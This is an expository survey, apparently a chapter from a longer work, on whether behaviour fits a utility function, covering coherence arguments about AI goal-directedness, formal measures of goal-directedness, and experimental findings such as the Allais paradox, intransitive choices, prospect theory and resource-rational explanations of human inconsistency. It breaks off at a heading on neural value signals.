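The alternative is to rank the four drinks and say that Omar takes whichever ranks higher. Leaving out ties, there are 24 possible rankings, so it takes $\log_2 24 \approx 4.6$ bits to specify one. Omar may sometimes depart from the ranking. The description therefore has to state the number of exceptions, which could be anything from 0 to 20 and so costs $\log_2 21 \approx 4.4$ bits. It also has to identify them. For $k$ exceptions, the total length in bits is

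$$L(k) = \log_2 24 + \log_2 21 + \log_2 \binom{20}{k}$$

where the last term counts the ways of picking $k$ choices out of 20.

| Exceptions | Bits to name them | Total bits (from unrounded figures) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 10.2 | 19.1 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 21.2 |
| 5 | 13.9 | 22.9 |

The ranking is shorter than the list as long as Omar makes no more than three exceptions. With five exceptions, it takes 22.9 bits, compared with 20 for the list. If Omar had tossed a coin for each choice, the chance of his choices perfectly matching some ranking would have been at most 24 in 1,048,576, or about 1 in 44,000. Dewey's function is no shorter than the list, because specifying which 20 choices get the 1 also takes 20 bits.

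The saving grows with the number of goods. For 100 goods, recording one choice for every possible pair takes 4,950 bits, while a ranking takes about 525. Shah recommends also viewing the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a result about compact description. There are infinitely many lotteries over 100 goods, but if someone's preferences over them satisfy the axioms, 100 numbers are enough to describe those preferences.

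A ranking should also describe the choices better than other short rules do. "Always take the drink on the left" might fit all 20 of Omar's choices and would be even shorter than the ranking. Ruth's canteen choices fitted a ranking of the dishes perfectly, but she was actually taking whichever dish was nearer the door, which is a shorter rule than the ranking.

An observer could tell these two descriptions apart by moving the dishes. If the soup moves to the far end and Ruth walks past the pasta to get it, the ranking was right. The same idea is behind a further reply to Shah, that we should look at what a system would do in other circumstances. But the test only works if the observer chooses a utility function before the change. Dewey's function assigns a value to every possible history, including those that never happen, so an observer who fills in the values afterwards can make it fit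 any result. By contrast, a ranking fitted to Omar's first ten choices can fail to predict the next ten.

### Grace's reply

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that coherence does not rule out any behaviour but argues that it can still make some behaviour more likely. On this view, an agent's coherence depends on its actual preferences and beliefs, and finding a utility function that fits its behaviour does not show that those preferences are consistent.

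Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. The first couple are happy sitting there. In the second car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are stationary, so a utility function that assigns 1 to staying put fits both. But the second car will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument.

In another of Grace's examples, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the $5 membership offered. The assistant might have wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if it instead wants to save money and get a good membership, and weighs the two differently from one comparison to the next, its preference for money gives it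 a reason to change. Its makers and users have a similar reason to change it.

Grace also guesses that correcting incoherence would, on average, make a system more goal-directed. For example, a creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to come to want some elaborate sequence of trades. It will then waste less and pursue much the same things more effectively.

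This is plausible, but Grace offers it as a set of hypotheses and does not know how strong the pressure is. Humans have remained incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years, which suggests that the pressure is often weak. The reply also depends on the system having internal preferences that can conflict. That makes it a mechanistic claim, which can't be established by showing that a utility function fits the behaviour.

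### The intentional stance

Fernandez's proposal resembles an older idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking the intentional stance towards a system means predicting its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, as when someone expects a chess program to protect its queen because it "wants" to win. Taking the physical stance means predicting the behaviour from the system's parts and the laws of physics. Dennett held that attributing goals to a system is justified when it helps to predict what the system does.

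McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) expressed part of this idea mathematically in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The theorist attributes to the system a model of its environment, which may be inaccurate, and an event that counts as success. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour gives the highest possible chance that success occurs at least once in the environment as modelled.

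They proved that every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial. They also found that a behaviour is the only best response to some attribution exactly when it is deterministic, meaning that the same history always leads to the same action. For any such behaviour, the theorist can suppose that the system believes a single wrong move will make success impossible. This is Dewey's construction in another form. Random behaviour can't be uniquely best, because it is a mixture of deterministic behaviours, and if the mixture is optimal, each of them is too.

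One might hope to exclude the trivial attributions by requiring the system's supposed beliefs to change sensibly as it learns. This doesn't help. If an attribution is permissible now, then after the system acts and receives new information, an updated version of it is permissible too. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, with the added assumption that success has not yet occurred. (The guarantee can fail for systems with limited memory.)

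McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework omits a crucial part of Dennett's view, that the intentional stance is much more useful for some systems than for others. The framework identifies the permissible attributions but cannot rank them, and they doubt that explaining a real agent by the trivial attribution would ever be fruitful. Their results therefore confirm Shah's point in a more general setting, and show that the problem remains even when we know how a system would behave in every circumstance.

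### Scoring goal-directedness

Other researchers have tried to supply the missing ranking by measuring how useful a goal is for prediction. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, illustrate their measure with a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right and runs one way or the other. Give getting the cheese a utility of 1 and missing it a utility of −1. They then consider a family of model mice, each of which picks direction $d$ with probability

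$$\pi_\beta(d) = \frac{e^{\beta U(d)}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta U(d')}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the model mouse gets the cheese. At $\beta = 0$ it moves at random, and as $\beta$ grows it heads for the cheese more often. Each model is as random as possible for its level of success, so it adds no further assumptions about the mouse.

The score is how much better the best of these models predicts the real mouse than a coin toss would. Suppose the real mouse runs towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model has $\beta = \ln 2$, which makes it predict the cheese with 80% probability. The average logarithm of the probability it assigns to what the mouse does is −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two directions. Knowing the 80% mouse's goal saves about 0.28 bits per choice,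 in the units of Omar's example.

Every deterministic policy could get the highest possible score for goal-directedness if its goal were simply to do what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore let an observer measure goal-directedness towards variables that exclude the system's own actions, such as whether it gets the cheese. For the same reason, they think scoring a language model on how well it aims at the text it writes would reveal little. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score, and a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect.

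They also tested the measure in a simulated grid of 40 squares, where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. As they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the best policy's score for the stated goal fell, because more policies reach an easier goal and reaching it is therefore weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. When the program instead searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, as if only those squares were the goal.

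The score depends on which variables the observer thinks to measure, so a system with an unexpected goal may score misleadingly low. It also depends on the situations the system encounters. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference leads them into different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that examining the mechanism inside a system might overcome both problems, though they considered behavioural measures more practical at the time.

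Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways in which a policy might have arisen. One is to draw a reward function at random and then find a policy that does nearly as well as possible by it. The other is to draw a policy at random. Their score is the ratio

$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{drawn by way of a reward})}{P(\pi \mid \text{drawn directly})}$$

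A twitching policy is about as likely to come from either source, while a policy that heads steadily for one place is more likely to come from a reward. The researchers could not calculate the ratio of the two likelihoods directly for large systems, so they trained classifiers to estimate it. In small artificial environments with ten states, the best clue was how often a policy stayed where it was, which policies that came from rewards did less often.

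They also tried an analogue on a language model, Llama 2. They trained some copies on their error at every token and others on their error at just one or ten randomly chosen tokens in each text. A classifier could use the models' internal activity to tell these copies apart, even on a different set of mathematics problems, so the training method left a detectable trace. It is much less clear that the trace is goal-directedness, since the link between scoring fewer tokens and having goals is only an analogy.

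### Separating preferences from mistakes

Omar's three exceptions might have been slips, or he might have wanted juice those times. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone cannot settle questions like this. They split an agent into a reward function $R$, which represents what it wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into actions and contains all its skill, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $p(R) = \pi$.

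For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, there is a planner (a function from rewards to policies) that maps that reward function to $\pi$. One such planner outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward is. So if an observer assumes nothing about how rational people are, someone's behaviour is compatible with their wanting anything. More data doesn't help, because this is true even if the observer knows the whole policy.

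A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, as in Omar's example. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three explanations that are very simple and plainly wrong:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner always produces $\pi$.
- The agent gets 1 for each action in $\pi$ and 0 for any other, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. This is essentially Dewey's construction.
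- The agent gets −1 for each action in $\pi$ and 0 for any other, and its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. A programmer can build each of these three from the policy with a few extra lines of code, so they are close to that minimum length. A realistic account of a person would probably be longer. For example, people will pay more for goods after thinking about an irrelevant high number, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a realistic account would have to include its strength in each case. Armstrong and Mindermann support this part of the argument with examples but leave it as a conjecture. They also note that what counts as simple depends on the programming language, and that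 someone could design a strange language in which the realistic account was the shortest.

Another of their results does not depend on the conjecture. If a planner and a reward fit someone's behaviour, then so does the opposite reward with a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it is given, and the two explanations are about equally complex. Omar's choices fit a ranking with tea at the top if we assume he always takes the drink he ranks higher, but they fit the reverse ranking equally well if we assume he always takes the one he ranks lower. MacDermott and colleagues' score cannot distinguish the two explanations either, because a mouse that reliably runs away from cheese scores as high as one that reliably runs towards it.

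Nobody would believe that Omar hates tea and keeps choosing it by mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared "normative assumptions", their term for beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These assumptions can be reasonable, and an observer who starts with a few may be able to infer the rest from data, but no one can derive all of them from the behaviour they are trying to explain. Economists rely on one when they treat a purchase as evidence of what the buyer prefers. That assumption is often accurate enough, but behaviour does not always show what a person wants, since someone who misses a train may have meant to catch it.

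## How far human choices fit a utility function

If an observer fixes the list of outcomes in advance, a person's choices can fail to fit a utility function. Psychologists and economists have documented many such failures since the 1950s. Some conflict with every utility function, some only with expected utility, and some only with a utility function based solely on money.

### The Allais choices

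The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known problem for expected utility in the early 1950s. In a common version, a person chooses between £1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain £1 million. The same person then chooses between an 11% chance of £1 million and a 10% chance of £5 million. Many people choose the chance of £5 million, because the two probabilities look almost the same.

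No utility function makes both choices maximise expected utility. Taking the certain million requires

$$u(1\text{m}) > 0.10\,u(5\text{m}) + 0.89\,u(1\text{m}) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

Subtracting $0.89\,u(1\text{m})$ from both sides leaves

$$0.11\,u(1\text{m}) > 0.10\,u(5\text{m}) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

Going for the £5 million in the other pair requires $0.10\,u(5\text{m}) + 0.90\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1\text{m}) + 0.89\,u(0)$. Subtracting $0.89\,u(0)$ from both sides gives

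$$0.10\,u(5\text{m}) + 0.01\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1\text{m})$$

which is the exact reverse. The contradiction doesn't depend on how rich or how cautious the person is.

The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped to found modern expected utility theory, set out the problem as a lottery with 100 tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain million | £1m | £1m | £1m |
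| Gamble | £0 | £5m | £1m |
| 11% chance of £1m | £1m | £1m | £0 |
| 10% chance of £5m | £0 | £5m | £0 |

Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whatever the person chooses. The other eleven tickets offer the same choice in both pairs, so the independence axiom implies that the person should choose the same way both times. When Allais posed the problem, Savage made the usual choices, but after drawing up the tickets he decided that choosing the larger prize had been a mistake. But when the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave students written arguments for and against the axiom in 1974, most of those who had violated it stuck to their choices.

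The Allais choices rule out only expected utility. A person who makes them can still rank all four options without contradiction, so some utility function over gambles fits, though it isn't a probability-weighted average of the utilities of the prizes. A defender could save expected utility by counting "nothing, after turning down a certain million" as a worse outcome than plain "nothing". People do feel regret, but unless someone measures it separately, this redefines the outcomes to suit the choices.

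The effect is also less dependable than its fame suggests. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) pools 81 experiments from 29 studies and calls the effect "fragile". It tends to appear when the sums are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when the experimenter lists each gamble's probabilities instead of describing it in stages. When the risky gamble splits its probability equally between the best and worst prizes, people tend to make the opposite pair of choices. That pair also violates independence, so the fragility counts against theories built to explain Allais's pattern more than it supports expected utility.

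### Circular choices

In 1969 Tversky looked for choices that no utility function could fit. Participants chose between pairs of gambles from a set of five. Across the set, the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in equal steps, while the prize fell from $5 to $4. Tversky showed each chance as the shaded part of a wheel, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win, and people could choose the larger prize. The difference in chances was easy to see between the first and last gambles, so there people could switch to the better chance.

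Someone who chooses like this prefers the $5 gamble to the $4.75 one, and so on down to the $4 gamble, but prefers the $4 gamble to the $5 one. No utility function can fit these choices, because it would have to give the $5 gamble a higher number than itself. Tversky selected eight of 18 students because a preliminary session suggested that they might show this pattern, and most of the eight then did. The result shows that circular choices can happen, but not that they are common.

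Showing that a preference is circular is also harder than it looks. Tversky's participants saw each pair many times and didn't always choose the same way, so he used the option they chose most often from each pair. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues argued in 2011 that these majority choices can be circular even if the person's preferences never are. Suppose Priya's ranking of three gambles changes with her mood. A third of the time she ranks them A, B, C, a third of the time B, C, A, and a third of the time C, A, B. She will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A, even though her ranking is consistent at every moment.

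Such mixtures of rankings can't produce every pattern. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C must put A above C, which implies that

$$P(A \text{ over } B) + P(B \text{ over } C) - P(A \text{ over } C) \leq 1$$

Priya's figures give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, just within the limit. If she followed the circle 90% of the time, the total would be 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7, and no mixture of rankings could explain her choices. Regenwetter and colleagues re-examined Tversky's data along with more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found that a mixture of transitive preferences fit many of the data sets that were supposed to show intransitive ones.

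This is a good defence of transitivity, but it means dropping the idea that each person has one utility function. Priya has three, and predicting her next choice requires knowing how often she uses each. If she changed her ranking between shopping trips, her purchases could fail GARP, a consistency test, even though each trip made sense by itself.

### Prices that contradict choices

Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic found a different kind of conflict in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets such as these:

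- A safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- A long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

People were shown pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot. They chose one bet from each pair and later put a price on each bet separately. In one pair, the safe bet wins $3.95 on average and the long shot $3.94. Of 173 participants in one experiment, 127 gave the long shot the higher price in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to get rid of these reversals, partly by using real money, but failed.

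Suppose Tom chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. If each price is the sum he likes as much as the bet, then he prefers the safe bet to the long shot, likes the long shot as much as $6, prefers $6 to $4, and likes $4 as much as the safe bet. His preferences form a circle, so no utility function fits them.

The other possibility is that people express different preferences when asked for a price than when asked to choose. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested this in 1990 and attributed most reversals to people overpricing the long shot, and only about a tenth to circular preferences. People probably overprice it because answering in dollars makes them focus more on the size of the prize, which is also in dollars. Tom's choices might then fit one utility function and his prices another, so an economist who estimated his utilities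 from his prices would predict his choices badly.

### Adding a third option

A utility function gives each option a number that doesn't depend on what else is available, so a new option should not change anyone's ranking of the old ones. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) uses job candidates to illustrate an apparent exception, the similarity effect. Candidate A has a good personality and a poor work ethic, candidate B is the reverse, and employers like the two about equally. A third candidate, S, is very similar to A. When S is added, employers choose A much less often but B almost as often as before.

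The similarity effect can reverse the order of A and B. Imagine 100 employers, of whom 52 rank both A and S above B, while 48 rank B at the top. When only A and B apply, A wins by 52 to 48. When S applies too, the 52 might split evenly between A and S, so that B leads A by 48 to 26. Sripada treats the similarity effect as a decisive problem for standard expected utility theory, but no employer in this example changes their ranking. The shift in the group's choices rules out the simple theory that each candidate has a fixed appeal that determines their share of those choices. Ruling out a utility function for an individual would require the same employer to choose A from the pair and B from the three.

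The attraction effect is stronger evidence. It occurs when adding an option that is clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B raises the share of people who choose A. This can't happen if people's rankings are fixed, because anyone who ranks A first of three would also choose it from two. *Efficiently irrational* (Glimcher, 2022) gives an example with money. Someone chooses a certain $3 over a 50% chance of $10 when a 50% chance of $3 is also on offer, but chooses the chance of $10 when that useless third option is removed. No utility function over those options fits both choices.

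### What prospect theory keeps and drops

Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people choose between gambles. One of their experiments shows why they rejected measuring utility by a person's total wealth. They asked one group to imagine receiving 1,000 and then choosing between another 500 for certain and a 50% chance of another 1,000. A second group imagined receiving 2,000 and then choosing between losing 500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing 1,000. In both groups, the certain option left people 1,500 better off, and the gamble left them either 1,000 or 2,000 better off with equal probability. But 84% of those choosing between gains took the certain option, while 69% of those choosing between losses took the gamble.

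These answers are consistent with a utility function over gains and losses, as in prospect theory, but not with one over final wealth. Prospect theory measures outcomes from a reference point, usually what the person has now, and makes a loss count for more than a gain of the same size (about twice as much, by a later estimate). Each further pound of gain or loss matters less than the one before, which makes people cautious about gains and willing to gamble to avoid losses.

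Prospect theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights. In the version that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, a gamble with a probability $p$ of the prize $x$ and a probability $q$ of a smaller prize $y$ is worth

$$V = w(p)\,v(x) + [\,w(p+q) - w(p)\,]\,v(y)$$

where $v$ is the value of a gain and $w$ turns a probability into a weight. With their typical estimate for gains, $w(0.10)$ is 0.186, $w(0.11)$ is 0.195, $w(0.99)$ is 0.912 and $w(1)$ is 1. Going from a 99% chance to certainty therefore adds 0.088 to the weight, while going from a 10% chance to an 11% chance adds only 0.009.

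These weights are enough to allow the Allais choices. If winning nothing has a value of 0, a person takes the certain £1 million when £5 million is worth less than 1.47 times as much to them, and chooses the larger prize in the other pair when it is worth more than 1.05 times as much. Anyone between these limits makes both choices. Under expected utility, both limits are 1.1, so nobody is between them. The fit isn't perfect, since Tversky and Kahneman's typical value curve, estimated from much smaller sums, would make £5 million worth about four times as much as £1 million. To allow both choices, the curve would have to flatten out faster for very large sums.

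Prospect theory does not value outcomes by final wealth or weight them by their probabilities, but it still assumes that a person assigns each gamble a number and picks the gamble with the highest. As long as the reference point stays fixed, the person's choices fit a utility function over gambles. The 1979 version could predict that people would choose a gamble plainly worse than another. *Ever since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) mentions this as part of the reason for the 1992 version, which rules out such choices.

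Moving the reference point causes more problems. Glimcher gives the example of Nick Leeson, the trader whose bets bankrupted Barings Bank in 1995. Leeson began by hiding a £20,000 mistake and took bigger risks as the losses grew to £827 million. According to Glimcher, Leeson kept measuring the accounts against the level they had once reached, and so accepted bets that had previously looked too risky. Someone whose reference point shifts like this can pay to undo a trade they have just made. Prospect theory also values each gamble separately, so it can't explain why adding a third option would change the ranking of the other two.

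### How large the departures are

Experiments like Allais's and Tversky's use the choices most likely to expose a theory's flaws, so they don't show how well a utility function describes people in general. To study this, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested 1,182 adults from a panel representative of the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each participant made 25 choices online, each time dividing points between two accounts. The computer would pay out only one of the accounts, with equal chances for each. Points were cheaper in one account than in the other, and the prices changed from round to round.

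The Dutch participants averaged 0.881 on the CCEI, where 1 means perfect consistency with some utility function. Simulated participants who chose at random averaged 0.659, so the Dutch average is about two-thirds of the way from random choice to perfect consistency. Choi and colleagues found that 22.8% of participants never violated GARP and 45.2% scored above 0.95, a common threshold for near-consistency. The index reflects a person's worst contradictions, so a single careless choice can lower the score of someone whose other choices are consistent.

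High-income, well-educated and younger participants scored higher. Among 517 households, those where the person in charge of the finances scored one standard deviation higher had about 18% more wealth, after allowing for income, education and other characteristics. The link remained when Choi and colleagues added further controls, such as past income. This suggests the scores measure something that matters outside the experiment, although a correlation can't prove that consistent choices made anyone richer.

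Passing GARP is a low standard for people, as it was for the worms that passed it. A participant who always put every point in the same account would score a perfect 1, even when that account was the more expensive one. Suppose a point costs 1 in the blue account and 2 in the red. Someone who buys one blue point and two red ones spends 5. They could have bought two blue points and one red one for 4, with the same even chance of being paid one point or two. Their choice fits a utility function that favours the red account, but not any sensible utility function over money. Choi and colleagues checked for such mistakes by adding a mirror image of each choice, with the accounts swapped, and recalculating the scores. The average fell to 0.733. They also point out that people may handle a complicated problem by following a simple rule, which can make their choices consistent without revealing what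 they really prefer.

Dembo and colleagues ran a harder test on students at two Californian universities. Each student made 50 choices between three equally likely accounts, and the researchers scored these choices against three increasingly strict requirements.

| Choices must fit | Share of students scoring above 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Some utility function | 63.1% |
| A utility function that favours better chances of more money, whichever account pays it | 28.0% |
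| Expected utility | 16.1% |

Only 16.1% of the students fitted some utility function perfectly, and none met either of the stricter requirements perfectly. Dembo and colleagues found that, at the 0.95 threshold, 72% of students failed even without the requirement of expected utility, and adding it excluded only another 12%. For 85.1% of students, the gap between their choices and any sensible ranking of gambles was larger than the further gap between such a ranking and expected utility. Theorists had spent decades relaxing the independence axiom to accommodate the Allais paradox, but most of these students' departures from expected utility were violations of more basic assumptions that those theorists had left alone.

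The experiment is also evidence against circular preferences as the explanation for the inconsistencies. Every student who violated GARP contradicted themselves directly between two choices, although with three accounts they could have violated it solely through chains of three or more choices. Someone with definite but circular preferences would not contradict themselves directly. Mistakes, shifting preferences or an inability to rank some of the options would explain the direct contradictions better.

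For a student who scores above 0.95, a utility function is a good approximation, and far better than treating their choices as random. For most Dutch adults, it describes much of what they do but misses something substantial. Both experiments involved money, a few accounts and visible prices, so neither measures how consistently people trade off a career against a friendship.

### Whether the inconsistencies are optimal

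Some researchers accept these findings but deny that they show people failing to maximise utility. They argue that choosing well takes time, attention and energy, so even someone maximising utility would sometimes choose inconsistently if they took those demands into account.

Glimcher argues that precision takes energy, so sometimes picking the second-best chocolate bar is better than using the extra energy needed to avoid such mistakes. The brain uses about 400 of the roughly 2,000 kilocalories a person eats each day. If ten times the precision required ten times the energy, a person would need another 3,600 kilocalories a day, nearly tripling what they eat. A brain with limited precision should also use it where it helps most. Someone who chooses between snacks every day and between cars once a decade should distinguish finely between values in the range of snacks.

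Glimcher proposes that the brain does this through divisive normalisation, a calculation that researchers first studied in vision. The signal for option $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{V_i^{\alpha}}{M + \sum_j \omega_j V_j^{\alpha}}$$

where $V_i$ is the option's value, $M$ follows the values the person has met recently, the sum covers the options on offer now, and $\alpha$ and $\omega_j$ are constants. Suppose $M$ is 10, the constants are all 1 and two snacks have values of 6 and 5. Their signals are 6/21 and 5/21, a difference of 0.048. If a third snack with a value of 4 joins them, the signals fall to 6/25 and 5/25, and the difference shrinks to 0.040. With the same amount of random noise in the signals, the person will now take the worse of the original two more often, even if they never choose the third.

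One experiment tested a prediction about $M$. Hungry participants said how much they would pay for each of 30 snacks. They then spent 300 trials bidding only on the snacks they valued most, or only on those they valued least, before bidding on all 30 again. People who had been bidding on their least favourite snacks offered about 10% more than before, and those who had been bidding on their favourites offered less. The change faded over dozens of trials, as expected if $M$ was adjusting to the full range of snacks. The evidence on third options is less settled. Glimcher reports one study with only partly consistent results, and another that found no effect at first, though a reanalysis found a weak one.

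The basic model also can't produce a clear reversal like the one with the certain $3. In the snack example, every signal has the same denominator, so adding an option brings the signals closer together without changing their order. Glimcher acknowledges this limit and suggests that models with two stages, or with separate signals for each attribute, could produce such reversals.

Brochard and Daunizeau (2024), in *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts*, studied the tendency to give losses more weight than gains. They compared two experiments in which people accepted or rejected gambles with different ranges of gains in each experiment. Participants' loss aversion gradually adapted to the range they saw. The researchers explain this with an artificial neural network whose units can respond only within fixed limits. The network adjusts its connections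 to keep its inputs within those limits, so the weight it gives to a gain or loss depends on what it has seen before. If people work like this, someone could accept a gamble in one experiment and reject the same gamble in the other, and neither choice would reflect their preferences more accurately.

Resource-rational analysis generalises the idea. Bhui, Lai and Gershman, in *Resource-rational decision making*, review models in which people choose as well as their cognitive limits allow. In one kind of model, the cost is the amount of information a person uses about their situation. The best policy maximises

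$$E[U] - \frac{1}{\beta}\, I(S;A)$$

Here $I(S;A)$ measures how closely the person's actions depend on the situation, and a low $\beta$ means that attention uses up a lot of utility. The solution is to choose action $a$ in situation $s$ with a probability proportional to $P(a)\,e^{\beta U(s,a)}$, where $P(a)$ is how often the person takes that action overall. This resembles the formula for the model mice in the previous section, but it also favours habitual actions. Suppose someone drinks tea 80% of the time and coffee 20%. Today coffee would be better by one unit of utility. If $\beta$ is 1, the odds of coffee against tea are $0.2e$ to 0.8, so they choose coffee only about 40% of the time. Choosing tea so often is optimal in this model, even though it looks like a mistake, because working out each day which drink would be better would use up more utility than it added.

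If limits cause such errors, harder problems should produce more of them. Hong and Stauffer (2023), in *Computational complexity drives sustained deliberation*, found this in two monkeys. The monkeys chose from five pictures, each worth a known amount of juice, and got nothing if the chosen pictures added up to more than 0.8 ml. When one picture was worth exactly 0.8 ml, they usually made the best choice and picked it alone. When finding the best combination took more computation, they fell further short of it, and their choices looked more like settling for a good enough amount.

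In 2016, Andrew Howes and colleagues defended the attraction effect with an argument based on information instead of energy. Suppose someone is choosing between two flats, A and B, and can judge only roughly how good each one is. A third flat is a little smaller than A and costs slightly more. They can easily see that A is better than the third flat, which is some evidence that A is good, so they raise their estimate of it. The third flat gives them no similar evidence about B. A person who maximises expected value using these rough judgements and easy comparisons will sometimes switch from B to A when the third flat appears.

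If this account is right, the effect is consistent with utility maximisation, because the person's utilities stay the same and only their information changes. The account also predicts that the effect will disappear for someone who knows exactly how much each flat is worth to them, so an experiment could provide evidence against it.

The other defences change what is maximised. Glimcher says that the brain should maximise efficiency, not rationality in the economists' sense. Evolution or the slow adjustment of the brain's signals balances the benefits and drawbacks of precision, which add up over thousands of choices. The individual choices still contradict one another, and purchases made this way could fail GARP. These defences therefore claim that a process of learning or selection improves an objective, rather than that behaviour fits a utility function.

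Similarly, an economist could call the whole expression in resource-rational analysis, utility minus a penalty for processing information, a utility function. But it ranks policies rather than drinks, because the penalty depends on how the person behaves across every situation. Values for tea and coffee alone would not explain today's choice, which also depends on the person's other habits.

A theorist can also explain almost any behaviour by appealing to mental limits. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies here, since someone's behaviour can be made to fit any set of wants if the theorist is free to assume any limits. The defence becomes informative when researchers fix the limits beforehand and predict a new result, as they did with the direction of bids in the snack experiment. Showing afterwards that some limit would make a known bias optimal is much weaker evidence.

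### Whether all goods share one scale

Efficient-coding theories assume that the brain has values to encode. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, doubt that there is any overall scale of value for people to apply, even imprecisely. They think people compare options only by a more specific "covering value", such as how good a teacher someone is.

Walasek and Brown's main example is a university choosing between two job candidates. One has an h-index of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10, and the other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. The h-index measures how often other researchers cite a candidate's work. If only research matters or only teaching matters, the choice is easy. If both matter, the university has to decide whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching. Walasek and Brown think this question has no answer,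 because there is no overall "academic quality" that research and teaching both contribute to. Two qualities can be traded off if they contribute to the same broader value, called a covering value. An outgoing personality can make up for some disorganisation in a teacher, because both affect how well the person teaches.

This account would explain many inconsistencies in people's choices. Someone who prefers A today and B tomorrow may be thinking about research today and teaching tomorrow. Walasek and Brown expect the attraction and similarity effects to disappear if an experimenter tells people which quality to care about, such as battery life in a phone, though they offer this as a thought experiment. They also cite evidence that people can't put a stable price on pain relief. What people will pay depends heavily on how much money they have available, which would be odd if they already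 valued pain and money on a single scale.

When several covering values matter at once, a person can pick one of them or count how many each option wins on. Counting can make their preferences truly circular. Suppose a committee member ranks three candidates in the order A, B, C for research, B, C, A for teaching and C, A, B for administration. A beats B on two of the three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Priya had these same three rankings in her different moods, but her preferences were transitive at every moment because she used one ranking at a time. The committee member counts all three together, which makes their preferences circular even when nothing about them changes. Walasek and Brown connect this with Arrow's impossibility theorem, which sets limits on any method of combining several rankings into one.

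Walasek and Brown admit that it is difficult to prove that something doesn't exist, and their case rests on how much its absence would explain. They leave out choices between gambles, so their argument doesn't cover the Allais choices. The Dutch and Californian experiments can't test it either, since every account paid in the same currency. People also accept lower pay for a shorter commute and settle on amounts that seem reasonable to them. Walasek and Brown can reply that people settle such matters by rule or habit, but willingness to make the trade is at least some evidence that people can weigh pay against commuting time.

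Sripada objects that Walasek and Brown have refuted only the economists' version of a common scale, a utility function that summarises consistent preferences. A mechanistic scale is instead a quantity that a person builds up while deciding, and how they build it can depend on the other options. In one such model, attention shifts between the candidates' qualities, and each candidate's score rises or falls according to how they compare with the others on the quality in focus. When attention is on work ethic, only B gains. When it is on personality, A and S both gain, so they split the choices that A would otherwise have won. Adding S therefore takes away about half of A's choices and leaves B's share unchanged, which is the similarity effect, even though all three candidates compete on a single scale.

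If Sripada is right, a person could compute a value for every option and still make choices that no utility function fits, as Ruth did when she scored her lunches on a whim. But the same choices might come from someone whose attention wanders between qualities on one scale or from someone who switches between separate covering values, and an observer who saw only the choices could not tell which.

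## Whether the brain computes values in order to choose

Choices alone can't show whether a person compares options on a single scale, so neuroscientists have looked for such a scale inside the brain. Many researchers in neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make economic choices, think the brain assigns each option a number for how good it is, then picks the highest. They call the number a value and the scale a common currency, because it would let someone compare apples with concert tickets. Brain recordings and injuries can provide evidence for or against this claim, but not about whether a person's choices fit a utility function.

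### Neurons that track the value of juice

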